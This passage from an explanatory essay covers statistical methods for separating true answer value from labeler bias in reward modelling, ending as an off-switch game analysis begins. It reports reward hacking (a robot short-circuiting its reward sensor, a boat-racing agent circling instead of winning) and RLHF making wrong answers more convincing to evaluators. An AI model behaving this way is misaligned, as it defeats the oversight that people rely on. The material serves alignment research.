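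For 428 of the mothers, the researchers could also check medical records. Of the 84 in this group who had reported taking antibiotics, 34 had no prescription on record. Treating the records as correct gives an odds ratio of 1.21, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.87. This interval is much narrower, but Greenland warns that it depends on another doubtful assumption, since records can contain mistakes and women do not always take what a doctor prescribes.

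*Multiple‐bias modelling for analysis of observational data* (Greenland, 2005) applied this kind of analysis to studies of household magnetic fields and childhood leukemia. It found that conventional studies conducted after the early 1990s were of diminishing value, as the ceiling on m predicts if new studies share the biases of the old ones.

The approach is now called quantitative bias analysis. Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, describe three ways to treat a bias parameter: fix it at one value, vary it over a range, or give it a probability distribution. In each case, information about the parameter has to come from outside the main dataset, such as from other studies or expert opinion.

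They also recommend analyzing all the suspected biases together. In their example, a study of breastfeeding and asthma in Melbourne, parents reported both the breastfeeding and the asthma, many families dropped out, and the researchers had not measured high blood pressure during pregnancy. Correcting for these biases one at a time can mislead, because they may interact or push in opposite directions. Ratings of AI answers raise the same difficulty, since a long answer is often also confident and agreeable.

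### What unlimited data can determine

Econometricians call a quantity partially identified if unlimited data would narrow it to a set of values but not to a single one. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, gives an example from an HIV survey of 787 people, in which 699 tested negative, 52 tested positive and 36 results were missing. The rate in the sample was 6.6% if none of the missing results were positive and 11.2% if all of them were. Testing more people would make these two limits more precise, but it wouldn't close the gap if results kept going missing at the same rate.

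The behavior of the posterior in such cases is well understood. Write φ for the part of the model that the data identify, and λ for the rest, chosen so that the probability of the data depends only on φ. Bayes' rule then gives

p(φ, λ | data) = p(φ | data) × p(λ | φ).

The first factor narrows as usual. The second is the prior for λ given φ, which the data never change. In the labeling example, φ is V + b and λ can be b. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (Jiang, 2018) traces this result through two decades of work, starting with a 1998 paper by Dale Poirier. One of Poirier's examples, a constant plus a constant bias, has the same structure as V + b.

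Jiang extends the result to models that don't specify the full probability of the data, and shows that the limiting posterior is related to the prior cut off at the edges of the identified set. If the analyst knows only that b lies between −2 and 2, with every value equally likely, then with unlimited labels the posterior for V is the part of the N(0, 25) curve between 1.5 and 5.5. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) also shows that the posterior's support concentrates around the identified set and that the data carry no information about where in the set the true value lies.

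In ordinary Bayesian problems, people who start with different priors come to agree as data accumulate, but here they may never agree. If one analyst's prior gives b a standard deviation of 0.5 and another's gives it 2, their posteriors for V will differ even after unlimited labels.

Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, observe that if the prior is a proper probability distribution, the posterior always exists. For this reason, the statistician Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that lack of identification causes no real difficulty for Bayesians. This is mathematically correct, but it also means that software will return a mean and an interval for V, without warning, even when the labels contain little information about it.

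Florens and Simoni add that data can shift beliefs about an unidentified quantity indirectly, if the prior links it to an identified one. In the PRISM ratings, for example, the 5.56 points associated with extra length may be partly the real value of longer answers and partly bias. An analyst with identical, independent priors centered on zero for the two effects would attribute 2.78 points to each. This even split comes entirely from the prior, which treats the two effects alike, so more ratings would not change it.

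An alternative is to estimate the identified set itself, which doesn't require a prior on where in the set the truth lies. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models* recommends this when such a prior would be hard to justify. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) also uses the set to test assumptions. If the set is empty, no value of the target fits both the data and the assumptions, so a high posterior probability of an empty set suggests that at least one assumption is wrong.

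Suppose a developer assumes that no group of labelers has a bias above 0.5, and two groups rate the same answer 3.5 and 1.8 on average. The first average puts V between 3.0 and 4.0, and the second puts it between 1.3 and 2.3. These ranges don't overlap, so the assumption must be false. But if both groups overrate the answer by about 1.5 points, their ranges will overlap and this test won't detect that the assumption is false.

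### Corrupted rewards

The bell-curve example assumes that large biases are improbable. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked what an agent can learn without any such assumption. Their agent moves between states and observes a reward in each, which may differ from the true reward. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

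An agent's regret measures how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the true rewards. If any pattern of true rewards and any pattern of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret that any agent could have.

The proof constructs a mirror image of the world. Let true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let C be the function that turns a true reward into an observed one. Replace every true reward V with 1 − V, and replace C with a function C⁻ that first undoes the reversal, so that C⁻(r) = C(1 − r). Then

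C⁻(1 − V) = C(V),

and the two worlds produce identical observations. The agent must therefore behave identically in both. If it collects a total true reward of G over t steps in one world, it collects t − G in the other.

Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals available in the original world. The best total in the mirror world is t − m, so the two regrets add up to

(M − G) + (t − m) − (t − G) = M − m.

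At least one of them must be half of M − m or more, whatever the agent does. If the robot avoids the shower and bakes cakes, the reward for baking might be the corrupted one.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't surprising, since unrestricted corruption removes any connection between observed and true rewards. A second theorem is more relevant to a posterior over V, because it concerns a Bayesian agent that has a prior over true rewards and corruption and maximizes expected *true* reward. It also assumes much easier environments, where only a few states can be corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. Even so, with n potentially corrupt states, the agent's worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, or 0.99 for 100 states. An agent that maximizes observed reward does equally badly.

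After exploring, the Bayesian agent settles in the state with the highest expected true reward. But it could have made the same observations in a world where that state has the lowest true reward and a state that looked bad has the highest. Only those two states need to be corrupt. The agent has already seen everything it can observe, so it never discovers the mistake.

The theorem is about the worst case. On average over its own prior, the Bayesian agent does at least as well as any other, and it will usually do fine if it has good reason to give the bad world a tiny probability. But the theorem shows that the protection comes from the prior being right, not from the decision to maximize V.

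Learning from behavior doesn't automatically avoid the problem. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game, a machine watches a person act and tries to maximize that person's reward. Everitt and colleagues show that corrupt observations can still mislead such a machine, although they report that some AI safety researchers considered it immune because it uses observations only as evidence. Their example has two states. In the second, the machine always observes the person taking the action that favors staying. Either the person likes it there, or the machine's observations are faulty in that state and the person is trying to leave. Both explanations predict the same observations. A machine that assigns a low probability to faults will stay in the second state forever, even if the person wants to leave.

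Several assumptions would rule out these results. A uniform limit on the gap between observed and true reward would bound the loss, as in the earlier calculation with 2ε. Everitt and colleagues reject that assumption because their examples violate it. In one, an agent in a boat-racing game collected a high score by circling a lagoon while losing every race. They assume instead that at most q states are corrupt and that the agent can learn about a state's reward from other states. If more than 2q states supply information about it, a majority of them must be right. Information from a single state can also be enough to learn the true reward if that state is known to be safe.

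These assumptions suit faulty sensors better than human misjudgments. Everitt and colleagues say that irrational people and mistaken evaluations probably need different ones.

The worst case is also less severe for an agent that picks at random among the states with high observed rewards. In the easy environments, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its regret per step is at most about 0.06. This agent has no more information about V, but it is unlikely to pick one of the few corrupt states.

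### Preferences and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a similar result about people. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behavior and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R). To infer R, the observer needs the probability of that behavior given R, which is

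P(behavior | R) = Σ_p P(behavior | R, p) × P(p).

Without a prior on planners, P(p), this likelihood is undefined. The planner has the same role as the model of the labeler.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data cannot help. Even then, every reward function is compatible with the behavior, because for any reward function R there is a planner that ignores R and produces the same behavior.

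Consider a labeler who consistently prefers confident errors to hedged truths. At least four explanations fit equally well:

- The labeler wants accurate answers but mistakes confidence for accuracy.
- The labeler wants confident answers and chooses them without error.
- The labeler doesn't care about the answers and chooses out of habit.
- The labeler wants inaccurate answers but acts exactly like someone who wants accurate ones and mistakes confidence for accuracy.

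Most people would dismiss the last one as absurdly complicated, and the usual way to formalize that intuition is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running an explanation's planner on its reward function yields the behavior, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behavior. But once the behavior is specified, a few extra lines of code can describe a person who wants to do exactly what they do. That explanation, in which the person never makes a mistake, is therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.

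Reversing both the reward function and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the behavior, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would need many such details. They present this as a conjecture, and the problem of reversal doesn't depend on it. The whole argument does depend on a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

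The same symmetry exists in reward models. Suppose a developer adds a parameter k to the Bradley-Terry formula for how reliably labelers choose what they want:

P(labeler prefers x₁ to x₂) = σ(k × (V(x₁) − V(x₂))).

Developers always assume that k is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what is better. This assumption is hard to object to, but no set of choices could confirm it, because changing the sign of both k and V leaves every probability the same.

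The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the situation to two scientific theories that make identical predictions. The data never change their relative probability, but this is harmless for prediction because either theory works equally well. It matters for a system that acts on its beliefs about V, because two explanations that predict the same labels can recommend opposite actions.

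The way out is to make normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. Humans evidently share many of them, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions will be enough for data to determine the rest. One promising attempt they describe starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit systematic mistakes.

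Another possibility is to look inside the person or program. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and decides to call Bob's bet. She may want to win money and calculate the odds from the cards. Or she may want Bob to win, and believe from his confidence that he has a better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but a program that estimates the odds from the cards and calls when a win is likely differs visibly from one that estimates them from Bob's behavior and calls when a loss is likely. This works only if the observer knows what the program's variables represent, which is much harder to establish for a human brain.

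Developers may still be able to infer something about V despite both theorems, because the theorems allow every possible bias, whereas developers know a good deal about labelers. The theorems do rule out any method that gets this knowledge from the labels themselves.

### Is the prior on the bias arbitrary?

A skeptic could object that the analyst chose the N(0, 1) prior on b without supporting data, and that this choice determines the answer. The table gives the posterior for V after unlimited labels averaging 3.5, under different prior standard deviations for b.

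| Standard deviation of b | Equivalent unbiased labels | Posterior mean of V | 95% interval for V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 3.50 | 3.50 exactly |
| 0.1 | 400 | 3.50 | 3.30 to 3.69 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 3.47 | 2.49 to 4.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.37 | 1.44 to 5.29 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.02 | −0.62 to 6.66 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 1.75 | −5.18 to 8.68 |

The skeptic is right that the prior almost entirely determines the width of the interval. The intervals in the first three rows also exclude the true value of 2, so a bias parameter helps only if the prior allows for biases as large as the real one.

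But leaving b out of the model is the same as choosing the first row. Greenland makes this argument about the SIDS study, where the conventional result assumes that every mother's report was correct, "an extreme prior which no one holds". Someone who rejects the N(0, 1) prior as arbitrary and then reports 3.50 ± 0.04 has used a prior with a standard deviation of zero, for which there is even less evidence.

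Some analysts may want to give special weight to a bias of exactly zero. Gustafson studies priors that do this by assigning part of the probability to an assumption such as "the labels are unbiased" and spreading the rest over possible violations. In the labeling example, suppose the analyst gives 50% probability to b = 0 and 50% to the N(0, 1) prior. After unlimited labels averaging 3.5, the probability of no bias is 50.3%. The analyst can't determine from the labels whether they are biased, because an average near 3.5 was almost equally likely under both versions of the model.

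Data can also appear to support an untestable assumption. In the HIV survey, Gustafson compared a model that assumed results were missing at random with one that allowed any pattern. The data favored the first by a factor of 3.7, although they contain no information about the people whose results were missing. The first model did better because the second model's prior happened to imply that about half of all results would be missing, and only 5% were. The factor therefore reflects how many results were missing and doesn't explain why.

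Gustafson found that, on average, this kind of prior reduced the typical error by 16% if the assumption held half the time, and increased it by 12% if the assumption never held. Whether it is worth using therefore depends on how often labels are unbiased. Greenland is more critical of such priors, arguing that health researchers rarely have evidence that could strongly support one exact value without also distinguishing among the others.

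Simplicity doesn't justify setting b to zero, either. Jiang and Li (2015), in *On Bayesian Oracle Properties*, consider a quantity whose true value is 0.1, when the data establish only that it lies between −0.1 and 0.3. The simplest model that fits sets the quantity to exactly 0, which is wrong. More data will never contradict this model, so a method that favors simple models may settle on it permanently.

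Studies with known answers, such as Hosking and colleagues' check of crowdworkers, can inform the prior on b. They suggest how large a bias is plausible, although they are an imperfect guide to any new set of labels.

An analyst can also check whether the choice of prior matters for the decision. If the alternative is an answer known to be worth 1, the labeled answer has the higher expected value in every row of the table. If the alternative is worth 3.2, the labeled answer is better on average when the standard deviation of b is 1 or less, and worse when it is 2 or more. The analyst can't determine which row to use by collecting more labels of the same kind.

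## What evidence reduces uncertainty about the true objective?

Ordinary labels determine only the sum V + b. To separate V from b, the analyst needs a source of evidence whose errors differ from the labelers'. This could be a careful expert check, an observation made under other conditions, a later outcome, or what a capable model learned before it saw any labels.

### Gold labels on one answer

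A gold label is a costly label trusted to be free of the ordinary labels' bias. In the running example, the true value is 2, ordinary labels average 3.5, and the analyst has an N(0, 1) prior on b. Unlimited ordinary labels leave a posterior for V with a mean of 3.37 and a variance of 0.96, which is a precision of 1.04. Suppose experts now add m gold labels, which scatter around V itself with the usual standard deviation of 2. Each contributes a precision of 1/4, so

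posterior precision of V = 1.04 + m/4,

expected posterior mean of V = (1.04 × 3.37 + 2 × m/4) / (1.04 + m/4).

| Gold labels | Expected mean of V | Expected mean of b | Standard deviation of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.37 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 2.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 25 | 2.19 | 1.31 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 2.05 | 1.45 | 0.20 |

With 25 gold labels, the 95% interval for V typically runs from about 1.47 to 2.92, so it contains the true value and excludes 3.5. Ordinary labels alone could not achieve this, however many there were. Here they narrow the interval only slightly, since 25 gold labels alone would have given a standard deviation of 0.40. But they fix the sum V + b at 3.5, so a better estimate of V also gives a better estimate of b. Knowing b can be more useful than knowing the value of one answer, because the same bias may affect thousands of others.

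### Correcting a large sample with a small one

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general method for combining a few gold labels with many cheap ones. Suppose a developer wants the average true value of a large set of answers, all of which have cheap ratings from a crowd or an AI judge. The calculation has three steps:

1. Average the cheap ratings of the answers that have no gold label.
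2. Have experts label a random sample, and subtract the cheap rating from the gold label for each answer in it.
3. Add the average of those differences to the average from step 1.

In symbols, with ŷ for a cheap rating and y for a gold label,

estimate = (1/N) Σ ŷᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ),

where the first sum covers the N answers without gold labels and the second covers the n answers with them. The second term estimates the average of −b.

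Suppose true values vary between answers with a standard deviation of 1, and cheap ratings are too high by 1.5 on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of 10,000 cheap ratings has a standard error of 0.01 but is 1.5 too high. The average of 100 exact gold labels is right on average, with a standard error of 0.10. Combining the two is also right on average and halves the standard error to 0.05. Gold labels alone would reach that precision only with about 380 labels.

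The size of this saving depends on how closely the cheap ratings follow the true values, not on their average error. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most of the errors in assertive answers. Even if every error they flagged was real, their ratings would reduce the number of expert checks needed by only about 6%.

Bad cheap ratings can also make the combined estimate noisier than the gold labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the cheap ratings an adjustable weight, from ignoring them to using them fully, and reports that the tuned version is essentially never worse than either extreme. In small samples, however, the tuned method can do worse than gold labels alone unless the cheap ratings are sufficiently correlated with them, according to a proof by Mani and colleagues cited in *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). *ABC-Align* also cites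 a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) list the assumptions behind the basic method. The gold-labeled items must come from the same population as the rest, the model that makes the predictions must not have been trained on them, and its inputs must be available for every item. They tested violations of these assumptions on a housing dataset in which the true prices were known. Reusing the model's training data for the correction produced intervals that were too narrow. When a price's chance of being missing depended on the price itself, every method gave biased estimates, including the one that used only the observed prices.

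The first assumption is easy to violate when experts choose what to check. Suppose half of all answers are confident and overrated by 1.5 points, and the other half are plain and overrated by 0.1. A random sample gives, on average, the correct adjustment of 0.8 points. If experts check only the plain answers because they are quicker to verify, the adjustment is 0.1 points and the final estimate is still 0.7 points too high.

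Treating proxy labels as gold labels also distorts study planning. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which derives formulas for the number of gold labels a study needs, warns that it overstates a study's statistical power and leads researchers to collect too little data.

### Training a reward model on corrected labels

A correction to an average does not say which individual answers labelers overrate. To correct a whole reward model, developers can apply the same idea to the gradient, which is the direction in which each training step adjusts the model's parameters. Let g₁ be the average gradient on n examples with gold labels, g₂ the gradient on the same examples with the cheap labels of a "teacher" model, and g₃ the gradient on N other examples with the teacher's labels. The corrected gradient is

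g₁ + λ(g₃ − g₂).

The teacher's bias affects g₂ and g₃ equally, so it cancels on average, but the gold examples still limit precision. Frankel and colleagues show that, except in a special case, the variance of this gradient cannot fall below S/n, where S is the part of the gold gradient's variance that the teacher's gradient cannot account for. More teacher labels do not lower this limit.

Their method, ABC-Align, accepts some bias in exchange for less variance. It uses

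(1 − a − b′)g₂ + a·g₁ + b′·g₃,

where a and b′ are weights that it adjusts during training. The bias that remains is (1 − a) times the teacher's bias, B. With unlimited teacher labels, the best weight is

a = B² / (B² + S/n).

If B² equals S/n, then a is 0.5 and half of the teacher's bias remains. With nine times as many gold labels, a rises to 0.9 and a tenth of the bias remains. The method is meant to minimize total error, so it may leave some bias that the developer could have removed by accepting more noise.

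In the main reward-model experiments, Frankel and colleagues trained the scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They kept the human preference labels, or gold labels, for 1 to 10% of about 78,000 comparisons and simulated a teacher for the rest by flipping labels at random. With 1% gold labels and 20% of the teacher's labels flipped, ABC-Align picked the preferred answer in 77% of held-out comparisons. The best competing method reached 70%, and training on gold labels alone reached 64%. But random flips are label noise that enough labels would average out anyway.

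A smaller experiment is more relevant to bias because its teachers were real reward models, which disagreed with people mainly over features such as length and formatting. The table shows accuracy on held-out human preferences when 5% of the labels were gold.

| Teacher | Teacher's agreement with people | Gold labels only | Pooled labels, no correction | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
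| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling gold and teacher labels without correction did worse than using gold labels alone for the two weakest teachers, while correction never did. In the last row, ABC-Align unexpectedly gained five points from an untrained teacher, which agrees with people half the time and so should contain no information about their preferences. Some of the method's advantage may therefore come from its effect on training in general, not from better use of the teacher.

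"Gold" in these experiments means a human preference label. The correction removes the ways the teacher differs from human raters, so it would keep any preference the raters have for confident or agreeable answers. Frankel and colleagues' final experiment avoids this problem by using grade-school math, with a program checking the answers to some problems and a noisy reward model scoring the rest. Accuracy on new problems was 72.1% when the program checked 5% of the problems and 75.2% when it checked 30%, about 1.5 to 2 points higher than with the unbiased correction.

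### Where should experts look?

Experts' time is limited, so it matters which answers they label. The system described earlier, which requested ordinary labels by posterior variance, almost never returned to option A, the familiar but overrated answer. But if the system uses gold labels and models an independent N(0, 1) bias for each option, one gold label reduces the variance of V by about 0.19 for A and 0.27 for B. The difference is small, so experts would soon check A too.

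*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) studies how to choose items on which an AI judge needs help. People may disagree about an item, so the judge predicts what share of a pool of annotators would choose each label. The method treats this prediction as equivalent to some number of labels and estimates that number from labels already collected. Suppose a prediction of 60% "yes", 30% "unclear" and 10% "no" counts as five labels. If four annotators then all choose "unclear", the new estimate for "unclear" is (1.5 + 4)/9, or 61%.

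The method then separates aleatoric uncertainty about the next label, which comes from disagreement among annotators, from epistemic uncertainty, which is the judge's uncertainty about how the annotators are split. Lail tested this separation with 500 simulated three-sided dice whose odds were known. A commercial language model predicted 100 rolls of each die from a verbal description. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the die's true randomness.

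The judge's stated confidence was useless for this purpose, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 15 when it made the judge's predictions almost exact.

In a test on human disagreement, Lail compared ways of choosing a tenth of 3,113 sentence pairs for further labels. 100 annotators had labeled each pair. Choosing by estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty. But picking the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well as choosing by estimated ignorance, because the judge was roughly equally unfamiliar with all the pairs.

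On those sentence pairs, each of the judge's predictions was worth about five human labels. This resembles the earlier limit, where any number of biased labels was worth at most four unbiased ones. But the test treated the annotators' own distribution of labels as the truth, so the method found where the judge mispredicted the annotators and cannot find where the annotators themselves are wrong.

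### Observing a reward from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while in that state. If the state corrupts the reward signal, the agent never gets evidence that the signal is wrong. With what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, an agent in state s receives an observation about the reward of a state s′ that may differ from s, so it can check the reward of s′ from several states.

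Their example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state corrupts observations. From each state, the agent observes a reward of 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. Any other pair of true rewards would mean that both states corrupt observations, so the agent can conclude that these rewards are correct. An ordinary agent observes only the reward of its current state, so it would observe 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could then be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1.

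Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn all true rewards in finite expected time if it can observe each state either from a safe state or from more than twice as many states as can be corrupt. They compare how well different kinds of feedback meet either condition. An agent that watches a person act mostly learns about nearby states, which may be too few. Stories can describe almost any state, and the agent can receive them almost anywhere. It can receive careful human evaluations in a laboratory that its designers have made safe. The household robot that gets a maximum reading in the shower could leave and ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower has any value.

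When people rate an answer they have just read, the answer itself influences their rating, so this is closer to ordinary feedback. Running a program, or looking up a claim without first reading the argument for it, is closer to decoupled feedback. In the experiments where RLHF made wrong answers more convincing, the official answers came from people who had worked without the model's arguments.

Cross-checking depends on how much the sources' errors have in common. Suppose k sources each have a bias with variance τ², and any two biases have a correlation of ρ. The bias of their average then has variance

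τ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If each source's bias has a standard deviation of τ = 1 and the biases are uncorrelated, averaging four sources reduces the standard deviation of the bias to 0.5. If the correlation between any two sources' biases is 0.5, averaging four sources reduces it only to 0.79, and adding more sources can't reduce it below about 0.71.

Disagreements among the sources cannot reveal the error they all share. Li and Cai (2026) argue in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that if an answer's true value increased by any amount and every source's error decreased by the same amount, all the labels would stay the same.

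### Waiting for the outcome

Sometimes we can check an answer against what happens later, such as whether a forecast comes true, a repaired program runs, or a patient given medical advice recovers. How persuasive the advice sounded doesn't directly affect whether it was correct.

Outcomes are often noisy, because good advice can turn out badly, but averaging many outcomes reduces the noise. If outcomes scatter around V with a standard deviation of 6, compared with 2 for gold labels, each outcome gives a ninth as much information about V as a gold label. It would then take 225 outcomes to match the 25 gold labels in the earlier example, and those outcomes would reduce uncertainty about V more than 10,000 biased ratings would.

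Developers may learn the outcome only when a user followed the advice and reported back. Those users may differ from the rest, which would break the assumption that the checked cases come from the same population. An outcome can also be a poor proxy. The medical costs that the hospital software predicted were one, even if the records of them were perfectly accurate. An outcome reduces uncertainty about V only if it is closely related to what the designers want.

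### What a capable model already represents

A strong model may have learned enough from other data to correct some of its labelers' mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using a small model in place of a fallible human. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. Their measure of success was

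performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the larger model's performance when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. Adding a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to make confident predictions of its own raised this to nearly 80%. Results were poor for reward modeling, the task closest to learning what people want. Those models are long obsolete, but researchers are still working on the problem the experiment defined.

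Burns and colleagues suggest that the larger model already represents the task well, so the labels only need to indicate which of its abilities to use. Later work examines when a student corrects its supervisor and when it copies the supervisor instead. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews theories in which students improve because they cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that most explanations rely on the student having greater capacity, stronger or different regularization, or training that ends before the student fully learns the supervisor's errors.

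Li and Cai give an exact result for simple learners that approximate the supervisor's labels as closely as their features allow. The supervisor's error splits into a part that the student can represent, e₁, and a part that it cannot, e₂. If A is the student's average squared error after training on correct labels, then

student's error = A + average of e₁²,

improvement over the supervisor = average of e₂² − A.

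The student copies e₁ in full and filters out e₂, so a more accurate supervisor can be a worse teacher if the student can represent the supervisor's errors.

Li and Cai also show that unlabeled data may not be enough to tell whether training will help. In their example, each input has three features, u, z and v, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use u and z but not v. A supervisor labels each input 2u + z + v, and the student learns 2u + z from these labels. The true value is ½u + v in one possible world and −½u − v in another.

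| | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| True value is ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| True value is −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The inputs and the supervisor's labels are identical in both worlds, but training makes things worse in the first and better in the second. A few gold labels would be enough to tell the two worlds apart. The average of (gold label × v) is 1 in the first world and −1 in the second. With 25 gold labels and the usual noise, the standard error of this average is about 0.41, so its sign would indicate the wrong world less than 1% of the time. More generally, the number of gold labels needed to choose among several supervisors depends on how many differences between them remain unresolved, not on how many features the student has.

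Students can also learn misleading associations from their supervisors. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, consider a supervisor that distinguishes cows from camels partly by the background, since cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts. They compared the share of unusual pictures, such as cows in deserts, in the supervisor's training data with the share in the pictures it labels for the student. The student outperforms the supervisor given enough labels if the two shares are equal, but can fail to do so even with unlimited labels if they differ. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved the results in image-recognition experiments with 10 pairs of models.

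Human errors may be harder to filter out than a small model's. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behavior well, which would make human errors easy to imitate. Language models already represent length, tone and agreement with the user. By Li and Cai's rule, a student trained on human ratings would inherit errors that depend on these features.

Some recent methods try to decide when the student should ignore its supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) focuses on whether the strong model can already answer correctly. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network to predict whether each of the weak model's labels is correct, based on that model's internal activity. The paper notes that common confidence measures often rate confident errors as trustworthy.

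The largest reported gain came from AI agents that did the research themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which a model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion on a chat preference task. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

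One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, is very close to a posterior over the true label:

P(true label | weak label) ∝ P(weak label | true label) × P(true label).

The first factor on the right models the supervisor's mistakes, with error rates that depend on features of the example, such as the supervisor's confidence. The second is the strong model's own preference between the two answers before training. This preference is the outside information needed to separate the true label from the supervisor's error.

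When the team tried this method on Anthropic's production data with Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the score by only half a point, which was within the noise. They report that the strong model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels, though they suspect a better way of eliciting those preferences might have worked. Without an informative second factor, the formula provides little basis for overruling the supervisor.

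The 97% figure also does not show that weak labels are enough. The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn how much of the gap they had recovered. Those scores were computed from the correct labels, so the correct labels influenced the choice of method even though the student never trained on them.

### The limits of trusted evidence

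A bias measured on some answers may not apply to others. Suppose assertive answers have biases that vary around a shared average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the shared average has an N(0, 1) prior. Before any gold labels, the bias of a new assertive answer has a standard deviation of 1.12. One gold label on each of 100 other assertive answers, whose L is already known, reduces it to 0.54. Further gold labels on other answers cannot reduce it below 0.5. If cautious answers have a separate bias, the standard deviation for a new cautious answer stays at 1.12.

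Training can also change the bias after the developer has measured it. In the question-answering experiment with the task-specific reward model, RLHF added 24 percentage points to the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved, so a correction measured before training would have been too small by that amount.

Gold labelers also make mistakes, and Everitt and colleagues note that even careful human evaluations may contain systematic errors. If the experts in the first example share a bias with a standard deviation of 0.3, then 25 of their labels reduce the standard deviation of V to 0.45 instead of 0.37, and unlimited labels reduce it only to 0.29. The medical records in the study of sudden infant death had the same weakness.

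For some objectives, nobody can supply a gold label. Burns and colleagues give the example of a million lines of complicated code, which people could not reliably check for safety. The Anthropic team chose its task because correct labels let them score every attempt. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* distinguishes such problems from those with no gradable outcome. There may never be an outcome that settles whether someone should forgive a friend, or how an AI model should balance honesty against kindness. Developers can test a method on questions that experts can answer and then use it on questions that experts can't, but they have to assume that labelers make similar errors on both kinds of question.

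## Would an agent with the right uncertainty act safely?

Even if nobody can supply gold labels in advance, a person may notice that an AI system is about to do something harmful and try to switch it off. This helps only if the system allows itself to be switched off. Some researchers hope that the right kind of uncertainty would give it a reason to, because a system that is unsure what people want can learn from being stopped.

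They study this idea using assistance games, in which a machine tries to maximize a person's reward but has to infer that reward from what the person does.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a very simple assistance game. A robot is considering one action. It can take the action immediately and bypass its off switch, propose the action and let the person decide, or switch itself off. Let u be the action's value to the person, with switching off worth 0. The person knows u, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

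If the person allows the action exactly when u is positive, deferring earns u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. Compared with the robot's best choice on its own,

gain from deferring = E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0).

The gain from deferring is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative. But the person's choice has to depend on u. If the switch went off at random, the robot would learn nothing by deferring.

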